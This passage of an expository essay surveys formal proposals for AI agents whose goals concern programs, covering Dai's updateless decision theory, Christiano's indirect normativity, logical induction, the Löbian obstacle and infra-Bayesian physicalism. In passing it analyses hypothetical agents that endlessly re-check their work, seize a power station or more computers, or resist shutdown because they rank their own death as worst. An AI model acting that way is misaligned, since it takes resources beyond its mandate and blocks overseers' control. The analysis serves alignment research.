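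Benjamin Wesolowski found a way to add such a check to repeated squaring in the same year. Suppose the prover claims that squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The verifier picks a random prime, say 5. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by 5 gives 204 with remainder 4, so the prover sends 2²⁰⁴ modulo 77, which is 71. The verifier computes 71⁵ × 2⁴ modulo 77. Since 71⁵ leaves a remainder of 1, the result is 16, which matches the claim. With 80 trillion squarings instead of ten, the verifier's work would hardly grow, because finding the remainder of a huge power of 2 takes only a few dozen multiplications.

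The check shows that the output is right. It also shows that time has passed, but only if the prover didn't know the starting number in advance and nobody knows the factors of the modulus. Anyone who knew the factors could produce the output and the proof immediately. The amount of time is still uncertain because squaring speeds vary. Peffers's team squared about twenty times faster than Fabrot.

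A delay function certifies that someone did a lot of squaring, which is of little use to an agent whose goal-program does something else. The agent's builders could try to give the small program the same property by adding a fingerprint to its state and having each step compute a new one from x, k and the old fingerprint. If the program had to print the last fingerprint, knowing that x ends at 5 would no longer be enough. The agent would apparently have to compute a million fingerprints in order, and a succinct proof could then certify that it had.

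The program would then be a different one, and the agent could still look up each x in the six-value cycle instead of multiplying by 3. In the village, fingerprinting every state would force the agent to produce every afternoon in the right order, but the agent could still reuse a stored afternoon when a later one was identical.

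## Goals about a program's output, and beliefs about outputs not yet computed: from 2009

An agent that cares only about a program's output can guess it, which takes less work than computing it by any method. Whether a guess is useful depends on the program's role in the agent's goal, which differs between two early proposals. In the first, the agent cares about how certain programs run. In the second, a program's output defines what the agent cares about.

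### Preferences over execution histories

The first proposal came from the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post that began what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai's agent is itself a program, S. It receives a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. It has a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on that it cares about, and a utility function U on lists ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where each Eᵢ is an execution history of Pᵢ, or in other words its execution trace. For every possible Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these lists of histories. It then returns the Y for which

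Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

is largest. The choice of Y can affect the histories because some of the programs call S as a subroutine, or call something that always gives the same output as S.

This kind of utility function can express an output goal or a trace goal. U could be 1 for every history that ends by printing 5 (an output goal), or only for the history that passes through all 1,000,001 states of the small program (a trace goal).

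However, the small program never calls S, so its history is a mathematical fact that the agent's choices can't change. Dai notes that the agent can safely ignore any program that is logically independent of the agent's output. If the agent's list contained only the small program, the agent would have no reason to do anything, and its utility would be the same in a universe without computers. To give it a reason to act, the builders would have to put the physical universe on the list, treated as one enormous program that contains S, and define U to reward histories of the universe in which the small program runs somewhere. That requires a way to recognize a run among the states of the universe, which is the problem of the rock again. Dai lists how to faithfully translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about such a program as a major open problem.

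The other open problem is where the probabilities come from. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) restates the theory more formally, giving each program a set of histories that it might produce as far as the agent or its writers know. The small program can produce only one history, but someone who hasn't worked it out may have to list seven possible endings, one for each value of x. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies a probability for each.

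One of Dai's examples shows how an agent can use such probabilities to make a decision without running a program. The agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The prediction is the output of a program that the agent can inspect but may not have time to run. If the agent thinks this program is right with probability q, whether its policy is to pay or refuse, then its expected final holdings are 50 + 5,000q dollars if it pays and 5,100 − 5,000q dollars if it refuses. It should therefore pay if q is above 0.505.

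### A utility that is itself an output

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) uses a program to define the agent's utility. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal instead of writing out the goal. Christiano's procedure starts from a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, called H and fitted to brain scans, and another of a computer with unlimited time and memory, called T. Hypothetically, the person sits at this computer's terminal and can think for as long as necessary, create a pleasant place to work, and simulate colleagues to help. The process eventually outputs a number, which is the agent's utility.

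This definition has no inputs, so its output is as fixed as the 5 that the small program prints, but an agent can still try to increase it. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the 2012 discussion in which he presented the essay, Christiano explained that the hypothetical person can simulate the agent and choose the number according to what the agent does. The agent then influences the number in the same way that Dai's agent influences a program that calls it.

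Nobody could carry out this computation. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the agent only has to reason about the program's likely output. Another replied that in practice the agent might have to run the program, and might then consume the universe if the result required that much computing. The two points are compatible, because this agent has an instrumental reason to run the program only as far as doing so improves its decisions.

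Christiano argued that such an agent "can still have well-founded beliefs about U", the utility. If it can reason as well as people can, it can conclude that the person at the terminal would disapprove of torture, without simulating any of that person's thinking.

A commenter objected with a variant of the definition in which the builders supply only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans (a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse), and a brute-force search first finds the scans that match it. The definition still produces the same number. People who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably counts torture as bad, but an agent that can't break the hash can't learn this from the definition. Christiano's essay had suggested that an agent unable to reason as people do could borrow their models of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that the agent could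 build a usable model of a person with the computing power it would start with, and didn't see how anyone could answer its questions without a formal definition of torture.

The objection matters because the two definitions are extensionally equivalent, yet equivalent programs can differ greatly in how much they guide an agent that acts on beliefs about their output. An agent whose goal is to run the program doesn't depend on the program's meaning in this way. Given the version with the hash, it would start the brute-force search. The obscurity would slow it down, but it would still know what to do next.

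Another commenter worried that the agent would use its influence on the computation to make the hypothetical person produce a definition that is easy to satisfy. One answer was that the initial program should take no input and should not simulate the agent, at least until the people inside understood how to do so safely.

Christiano later extended the idea to choices. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of an action is how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The builders then don't need to work out the right decision theory, because the reflection would settle it. Until the agent knows the result, it can act sensibly given its uncertainty about what the result would be. After reflecting, he would need to be only as wise as the agent, since consequences the agent can't foresee can't affect its choice.

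Christiano calls the 2012 formalization the first precise goal he knows of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he doesn't regard it as an adequate way to control an AI. One of his concerns was that an AI might be able to acquire power before it could reason about such an abstract definition. A version he worked on nearly ten years later relies on questions that should be easier for an AI, such as what ordinary people would say if the AI had protected them.

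### Why probability theory leaves no room for a guess

Both proposals need probabilities for facts that logic already determines, which the standard theory can't provide. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains this with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows which program the computer runs can be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer didn't see and can't work out by thinking. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which the observer could work out but hasn't.

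Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but it leaves no room for uncertainty about the program's output. Its laws require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let B be the sentence "the small program prints 5". B follows from arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the program prints 5, however little time it has spent on the question. It must also assign probability 1 to every other logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood.

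The usual argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can arrange such bets, so to be safe from every bookmaker, a reasoner would have to know all of mathematics. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) should apply only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurd requirement but leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof. The question matters because people often hold reasonable opinions about statements they haven't proved. For example, after the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt more inclined to believe the twin prime conjecture, which puts that distance at 2.

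### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of the bookmaker but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner buys and sells this share at the price P_n(φ). A slow process of deduction proves theorems, and D_n is the set of theorems it has proved by day n.

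A trader is a procedure that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all the prices so far. The time it takes to work out its plan for day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would make the market impossible to run, because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up. If their orders change continuously, there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell.

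On day n, a trader's shares have a net worth under each assignment of true and false to sentences that makes the theorems in D_n true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks only a limited loss for unlimited possible gains. The logical induction criterion requires that no such trader can exploit the market, and a market that meets it is called a logical inductor.

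Suppose, for example, that the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. After that, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, gives each a budget, and merges their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. These gains add up to less than a dollar over all time, so neither the large trader nor any trader inside it can exploit the market.

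### An unexamined digit of pi

A share that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 should cost 10 cents until someone computes the digit. If the market charged 30 cents for such shares, a trader could sell one for each of a great many unexamined digits. It would collect 30 cents per share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents. The market can avoid such losses only by moving its prices towards 10 cents.

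The theorem behind this concerns an infinite sequence of digits, at positions that grow so fast that computing the digits is infeasible. Suppose the nth sentence in a second sequence states that the nth of these digits is a 7. The price of that sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents as n grows. The theorem assumes that no method available to the traders can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If there were an easy way to predict these digits, the market's prices would come to reflect it.

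A logical inductor finds patterns without waiting for proofs. After the small program applies its rule 10 times, 100 times, 1,000 times and so on, x is always 5, because each of these powers of 10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6. The sentence "after 10ⁿ steps, x is 5" is short even when carrying out the steps would take longer than the age of the universe. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if every sentence in an easily generated sequence is a theorem, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. The market would therefore come to price these sentences near $1 well before anyone could carry out the steps to check them.

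This guarantee holds only in the limit. For any margin of error, there is some day after which the nth price is within that margin on day n, but the theorem gives no bound on when that day comes. The agent's question, about a million steps, is only the sixth sentence in the sequence. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if we replaced its prices for the first billion days with arbitrary ones. The prices also obey all the laws of probability only in the limit, where every theorem has price 1 and every contradiction has price 0.

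The results about accuracy have a similar weakness. If a logical inductor assigns probabilities near 0.95 infinitely often, and the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 0.95. But the share may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. Assigning each sentence a probability of 0.5 may be the best anyone can do, and still look terrible after a billion in a row turn out to be true. Real beliefs about computation can be linked in this way, because many conclusions about the difficulty of problems depend on the same assumption.

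Later work has looked for reasons behind such beliefs instead of prices for them. In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, published a conjecture about random reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. For a typical circuit, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros. A circuit with no such input would be a remarkable coincidence. Neyman conjectured that whenever a circuit has no such input, there is a fairly short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that the same check would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. An agent with such an explanation would have a reason for its belief about the circuit's outputs without having tried the inputs.

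### Guessing against running

The agent can now compare guessing the output with running the program. Suppose a correct output adds 1 to its utility, running all million steps of the small program subtracts 0.1, and the agent hasn't noticed the cycle. It could run only the first 10,000 steps, which would subtract 0.001, and check x only after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It would find a 5 each time and might conclude with 95% confidence that the program prints 5.

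If the agent has an output goal, guessing has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949. Running the whole program has 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, assuming the hardware never fails, so the agent guesses. A full run would improve the result only in the 5% of cases where the guess is wrong, so the improvement adds at most 0.05 to expected utility. If only a run counts, guessing has an expected utility of −0.001 and the run still has 0.9, so the agent runs the program.

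Higher stakes can make the first agent run the program too. If a correct output is worth V, running is better when V − 0.1 is greater than 0.95V − 0.001, which is true once V is above 1.98. Builders who could specify only an output goal might try to get the program run by raising V. But that would also give the agent more reason to look for a better guess, and if it found one that was right 99.9% of the time, it would prefer guessing until V reached about 99.

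Logical induction doesn't determine which of these options the agent should take. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm is wasteful and makes no decisions, including decisions about what to think about. The algorithm eventually produces the 95%, but the agent needs a separate method to judge whether another 10,000 steps would be worth running.

### What a run-valuing agent still doesn't know

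An agent with a trace goal doesn't need to know what the program will print, but it still has to form beliefs about programs. For example, if only a finished run counts, it matters whether the agent's own program ever stops. The small program obviously does, but Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

Suppose a program never stops, but the axioms are too weak to prove it. The probability a logical inductor assigns to "this program stops" then stays above 0, even in the limit. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "this program stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows. If waiting costs nothing, an agent with these beliefs may wait forever because of the small remaining chance. If it has to pay for electricity, it will eventually give up.

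Christiano's proposal had the same difficulty, since the hypothetical person could accidentally start an infinite loop and never output anything. A commenter suggested interrupting the loop and restarting, as people do on ordinary computers. Christiano replied that the definition could cut off anything that ran for more than, say, a million years. But he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length, which rules out every fixed limit. Another commenter suggested giving the imaginary computer an instruction that reveals whether any given program stops. This change might work for an agent that only reasons about the output, but not for one that has to run the program, because no computer can carry out that instruction.

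The agent may also doubt that an optimized version of its program is equivalent to the original by the goal's standard. It could compare the two versions step by step and find that they agree every time. But if the program runs forever, the claim that they agree at every step covers infinitely many cases, and the agent's confidence may not approach certainty as it checks more of them. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can guarantee that confidence approaches certainty for all true claims of this kind while also being consistent in the limit. If the claim is true but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor will always leave some probability for a later disagreement. For the small program, a million comparisons would establish whether the versions agree, but they would involve running the original.

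Finally, the agent may doubt whether the run took place. A memory bit may have flipped, or the log may be false. This doubt is empirical, like the one about the coin, so thinking can't remove it. Proofs that someone held a trace or that time has passed can reduce it, but they rely on assumptions about computational hardness that the agent can't be sure of either.

### Checking without end

These doubts may keep an agent busy long after its program has finished. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the small program has run faithfully at least once and 0 otherwise, and that after the first run it thinks there is a 0.01 chance that something went wrong. Suppose also that each check would find and repair nine out of ten of the remaining faults. The first check reduces the doubt to 0.001, which adds 0.009 to the agent's expected utility. The second adds 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The gains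 never reach 0, and the goal includes nothing else that would give the agent a reason to stop, so a maximizer always prefers another check. In a 2014 book, Bostrom made the same point about an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips and which keeps counting them to be sure.

Checking could also have large effects outside the computer. The agent could build more computers and rerun the program on each, or take over the power station to rule out one more source of faults.

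If the agent's utility function subtracted 0.00001 for each check, the agent would make three checks and stop, because the fourth would add only 0.000009. But that penalty has to be part of the goal. An agent that wants only to run the program values electricity only as a means to that end, and once the program has run, it has no reason to save electricity except for more checking.

Rounding might also stop the agent. Computers commonly store numbers with about sixteen significant digits, so 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ is stored as 1. An agent that stored its confidence this way would see no further gain after fifteen checks. If it stored its probability of being wrong instead, it could continue for about 300 more. Its builders probably wouldn't want to rely on how the number is stored to make it stop.

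They could instead count any confidence above 0.9999 as full success. The goal would then be about the agent's confidence, and the agent could achieve it by any means that raised that confidence, including a delusion box. A deadline avoids this problem. If only a run that finishes by noon on Friday counts, nothing the agent does on Saturday can affect its success, so it has no reason to check. It would still have strong reason to take extreme precautions before Friday.

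### Trusting a successor

A long run may outlast the agent's hardware. The agent would then have to build a successor to continue the run, and would want to be sure the successor will do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Suppose the agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal theory T, such as ordinary arithmetic with a description of the agent's surroundings. It intends to build a successor that will adopt a plan only after proving in T that the plan keeps the run going. The agent can't foresee all these plans, since the successor may face problems that nobody has thought of. So it wants a general assurance that if T proves a plan keeps the run going, then the plan does keep it going. If □A means "T proves A", the agent needs T to prove □A → A for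 every claim A that a particular plan keeps the run going.

Löb's theorem implies that T can prove □A → A only if it can already prove A. The proof takes a few steps:

1. By a method of Gödel's, there is a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then A".
2. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it does so, and A follows. T can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □A.
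3. Suppose that T also proves □A → A. Combining the two gives □L → A.
4. That is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. T can then prove □L, and with step 3 it proves A.

So if T could prove □A → A for every plan, it would prove that every plan keeps the run going, including a plan to melt down the computer. An agent whose theory is consistent with the facts can't give its successor the general assurance it wants.

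The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten handovers, the current machine uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to improve itself indefinitely, but less serious for one with a program of known length. If the run will require a hundred handovers, the builders can start with T₁₀₀, provided they believe that theory.

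Another advantage of a fixed program is that the agent can study the processor's circuit and prove directly that it takes each state to the right next state. The agent doesn't need to trust the processor's reasoning, because the processor doesn't reason. The obstacle therefore applies only to the parts of the job that involve judgement, such as repairing the machine or protecting its power supply.

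Probabilistic beliefs avoid part of the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, is at least about p. The exception is paradoxical sentences about those later beliefs, where the inductor can expect to know better than its future self. A logical inductor also comes to believe, for any computable f, that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from its axioms, though it never becomes certain that no proof of any length does. Like the others, these results hold in the limit, and they concern what the inductor will believe, not what a successor will do.

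In 2025 James Payor worked through a small case in which agents that rely on proofs can approve successors after all. The agent proves only that there will be proofs that its successor's actions are safe, which follows from the successor's rule of never acting without such a proof. The agent doesn't have to infer that an action is safe from the existence of a proof. The people who build the agent make that inference when they decide to trust T.

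## A mathematical definition of which programs a universe runs: 2021 to 2025

Wei Dai's agent can prefer some execution histories to others, but to act on such a preference it needs a way to find a program's run among the states of the physical universe. Late in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who study the mathematics of AI agents, published infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a theory that defines a way to do this. An IBP agent tries to keep a number called its loss low. The loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A goal-program seems to fit this form directly, with a loss of 0 if the universe runs the program and 1 if it doesn't.

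Kosoy and Appel were working on a more general problem. In an April 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy illustrated it with an AI whose camera somebody covers with a towel. Standard models of an ideal agent describe the world as a stream of observations, in which "every pixel is black" is a very simple event. Such an agent has to take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. To a physicist this is absurd, because a camera under a towel is a complicated object with no special role in nature. Kosoy and Appel wanted hypotheses that describe the universe from outside. The agent would then locate itself by looking for places where the universe runs the agent's own source code, which requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program.

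### Beliefs about programs and physics together

An IBP agent has beliefs about programs and about physics. Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ the set of outputs they could have. Then Γ = Σᴿ is the set of all ways to assign an output to every program, and Kosoy and Appel call each assignment a computational universe. Only one is correct, and the others give at least one program the wrong output. For example, the small program prints 2 in some of them. Even programs that never stop get an output, but this causes no problems because nothing the agent sees could contradict it.

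Φ is the set of states the physical universe could be in, where a state can be an entire history. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis might describe the world in terms of quantum fields and another in terms of tennis balls.

The agent has beliefs about pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ, so its beliefs about arithmetic and physics can depend on each other. Someone who starts the small program on the office computer may not know what the program outputs or what will appear on the paper, but still expects the two to match. IBP uses this expected match to determine what is running.

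### Beliefs without a single probability

The agent also needs a way to represent ignorance without assigning probabilities. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains the idea with two urns. Half the balls in urn I are red, and nobody knows how many are red in urn II. If someone has no reason to favour either colour and describes all uncertainty with a single probability distribution, they must give red a probability of 0.5 for both urns. Many people still prefer to bet on urn I.

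A credal set can represent the difference. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members). For urn II, it might contain every distribution that gives red a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. For a bet that pays $100 on red, it would pay up to $50 with urn I but only $30 with urn II. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty.

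IBP uses a slightly more general object. A contribution θ is like a probability distribution, except that its values may add up to less than 1. A belief Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The expected loss is

Θ(L) = max Σ θ(x) · L(x), taken over all θ in Θ,

and the agent chooses the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible.

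### The bridge transform

Kosoy explained to Filan in plain words that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. To apply this definition, the agent has to imagine that arithmetic had given a different result, which makes sense only while the agent considers more than one output possible.

To make this exact, Kosoy and Appel add a third item to each pair, the set α of computational universes that the physical facts don't rule out. Suppose Γ covers only the small program and so has seven elements, 0 to 6. If a sheet of paper reliably shows the program's output, and that output is 5, then α is {5} and the program is running. If nothing physical depends on the output, then α is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and the program is not running. If a lamp lights only for odd outputs and it is on, then α is {1, 3, 5} and the program is partly realized.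 With several programs, α might determine that two outputs are equal without determining what they are.

The bridge transform takes a belief Ξ about pairs (y, x) and produces a belief Br(Ξ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution ω belongs to Br(Ξ) if it meets two conditions:

1. ω gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, we can replace each y in ω by s(y), delete the weight on any triple where s(y) is not in α, and then drop α, and the result still belongs to Ξ.

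In symbols, the second condition is that pr χ (s × id)₊ω ∈ Ξ for every s, where (s × id)₊ makes the replacement, χ does the deleting and pr drops α. Intuitively, we may change the results of programs freely as long as we keep fixed the information that the physical facts give about them. If α contains both 5 and 2, the physical facts are compatible with both, so replacing one with the other should never produce a situation that the agent considers impossible.

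Suppose the agent believes that the sheet always shows the program's output. The triple (5, {0, …, 6}, a sheet showing 5) then fails the test. If s turns every output into 2, the result is a pair in which the program outputs 2 and the sheet shows 5, which the agent's belief excludes. The triple (5, {5}, a sheet showing 5) passes because the altered version is deleted. If the sheet stays blank whatever the program outputs, the triple with all seven outputs also passes.

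Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. Describing the world in more detail doesn't change which programs are running, if someone could fill in the extra detail without evaluating any more programs. They also checked the definition against the usual model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. When no other programs are involved, the computations that the transform identifies as running are exactly the agent's responses to what it actually observes.

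### A lamp that is right nine times in ten

Most evidence about a program is imperfect. Suppose a program outputs a single bit, and a lamp shows it correctly 90% of the time. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the bit but knows these probabilities:

| Program's output | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The total variation distance between the two rows is half the sum of their absolute differences, or (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the upper probability that the program is not running is 1 minus that distance, or 0.2. This means that no contribution in the belief assigns a probability above 0.2 to the program not running.

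This follows from the second condition. Let a be the weight on "not running, lamp off" and b the weight on "not running, lamp on". If we change every output to 0, this weight has to fit into the first row, so a can be at most 0.9 and b at most 0.1. If we change every output to 1, a can be at most 0.1 and b at most 0.9. So a and b are each at most 0.1, and their sum is at most 0.2.

We could build such a lamp by having it show the result of a fair coin toss 20% of the time and the program's output the other 80%. It would be right with probability 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, but it wouldn't depend on the program when it showed the coin toss. If the lamp were always right, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be running. If it were right only half the time, the distance would be 0 and the program might not be running at all.

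Whether the program is running depends on the agent's beliefs about the wiring as well as on the lamp. If the agent knows that a perfect lamp shows the output, or that it shows the opposite, the program is running. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and can see only the lamp, the lamp is equally likely to be on for either output, and the program may not be running. If the physical state also records how the lamp is wired, the program is running.

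The definition would fail if the agent used a single probability distribution. Suppose the agent gives the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each, and the lamp is broken, so nothing depends on the program. Suppose also that a distribution in Br(Ξ) gives "not running" a probability p and divides the rest equally between running with output 0 and running with output 1. Changing every output to 1 wherever α permits would give 1 a weight of p + (1 − p)/2, or 0.5 + p/2. The agent's belief allows output 1 a weight of only 0.5, so p must be 0. Every such distribution that adds up to 1 then has the program running, although nothing depends on it. An agent with Knightian uncertainty allows any probability for 1, so p can be as high as 1.

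### Stating a goal as a loss

The loss is a function L(y, α) of what programs output and which of those outputs the physical world determines. Φ isn't one of its arguments, because different hypotheses describe physics in different terms. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent that wants paperclips should choose a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and want the universe to compute histories of that model with many paperclips. The agent then values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. An agent with this type of loss can't have a machine goal in the ordinary sense, because it has no way to prefer the office computer to a perfect simulation of it.

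To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its own source code acts as the policy says, then finds the worst expected loss. It applies this restriction only where the universe has run its code on every earlier stage of its memory. If someone starts a copy with invented memories, the agent treats that copy's actions as outside its control.

Kosoy and Appel show how to write a more detailed goal using the Game of Life. Suppose the agent wants as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Let Tₜ be the program that takes the states of a patch of cells and returns the state of the central cell t generations later. A fragment of history consists of a finite set C of cells at particular times and a record h of their states. The universe has realized the fragment if it meets two conditions:

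- Whenever C contains a cell at some time, it also contains every earlier cell that could have influenced it.
- For any earlier and later time in the fragment, every computational universe in α agrees that Tₜ, applied to the earlier states, gives the recorded later state.

The agent's loss is then

L_phys(α) = min over realized fragments (C, h) of [ max L(g) over all full histories g that match h on C ].

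The agent takes the best fragment that the universe has realized and assumes the worst about everything it leaves open.

The same construction works for the small program if we replace the grid with a single state ⟨x, k⟩. Let L(g) be 0 if g goes through the whole trace, and 1 otherwise. A universe that realizes only the first 999,999 steps has a loss of 1, because the worst full history contains a mistake at the last step. If the builders want to reward partial runs, they can set L(g) to 1 − n/1,000,000, where n is the number of correct steps before the first mistake.

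### Why running more could never be worse

Every loss in the 2021 theory obeys what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, which is roughly that running more programs is never worse. If α becomes smaller, so that the physical world settles more results, the loss can't rise.

The principle follows from the bridge transform. Whenever Br(Ξ) contains a contribution, it also contains every version of it that moves weight to smaller sets α, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the lamp example, the probability that the program is running is at least 0.8, and may be 1. Kosoy told Filan that a more detailed description of the world could always reveal computations that a coarser one left out. For all anyone knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes many suffering people. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted a program not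 to run, it would always assume that the program was running, whatever action it took.

An agent of this kind ranks the destruction of the universe as the worst outcome. Adding a separate world never makes an outcome worse in its ranking, however terrible that world is. A selfish agent of this kind ranks its own death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

The principle implies that an agent with a goal-program could not object to altered copies of that program. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case, but it follows from their results. Suppose the builders want their simulated village to run and don't want anyone to run a version with a plague added. They set a loss of 1 if the original doesn't run, plus 0.5 if the altered version does. Kosoy and Appel prove that the 2021 agent's expected loss is the same as if each outcome's loss were replaced by the highest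 loss among all outcomes in which at least the same programs run.

| Programs running | Loss as written | Loss the 2021 agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.5 |
| Altered village only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Original village only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the altered village makes no difference. The agent still wants the original to run, but it has no reason to prevent anyone from running the version with the plague, or to avoid running it itself if that's convenient. The word "unaltered" in the goal specifies which program to run, but doesn't rule out running others.

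Kosoy and Appel found the principle odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be flawed, or that people should perhaps accept the consequences. They also argued that the practical damage might be small, because an AI with the wrong view of bad worlds would mostly go wrong when it had to choose between a terrible future and the end of everything, or when it had some incentive to create several disconnected worlds. This is less reassuring for a goal-program, because a programmer debugging the village may run dozens of altered copies without any such catastrophe.

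### The conservative version

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had already mentioned a cheap way to escape monotonicity, which was to keep only the parts of Br(Ξ) in which as little as possible is running. They expected this to damage other properties that they wanted. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which Ogren published in April 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, develops this idea into a new definition. It calls the original the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform, CBr(Ξ). The construction has three steps:

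1. Take the maximal members of Br(Ξ), from which no weight can move to a larger set α without leaving Br(Ξ).
2. For each of these and every function s, replace the outputs and delete the inconsistent triples as before, and add the results.
3. Add all mixtures and limits of these contributions, and every smaller contribution.

Under this definition, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must. In the lamp example, every distribution in CBr(Ξ) that adds up to 1 assigns probability exactly 0.8 to the program running. The agent can now be confident that a program is not running, so its loss can be any function of y and α. In the village example, the agent acts on the loss as written and has a reason to prevent the version with the plague.

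The new transform lacks a property called refinement, which the liberal version has. Under the liberal version, an agent that narrows its beliefs about programs and physics never adds possibilities to its beliefs about what is running. Under the conservative version, it can. Ogren's counterexample has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which computational universe is correct concludes that α is {1, 2}, so physics and computation have no connection. If it then learns that 1 is correct, α becomes {1} and the computation counts as running, which its earlier belief had excluded.

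So learning an output can turn a program that was certainly not running into one that certainly is. If the agent's builders have forbidden an altered program, the agent has a reason not to find out exactly what that program outputs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a similar incentive as an advantage. An agent that doesn't want a simulated person to suffer can use rough reasoning to narrow down what the simulation would do, and avoid the detailed computation that would settle it. But the agent may then stay ignorant of things it needs to know, and the post acknowledges that such caution might interfere with learning.

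### Whether dividing a million by 6 is a run

Both versions of the transform depend only on whether the physical world determines a program's output, not on the program's steps. The rest of this test is an inference from the definitions, since Kosoy, Appel and Ogren don't discuss the case it covers.

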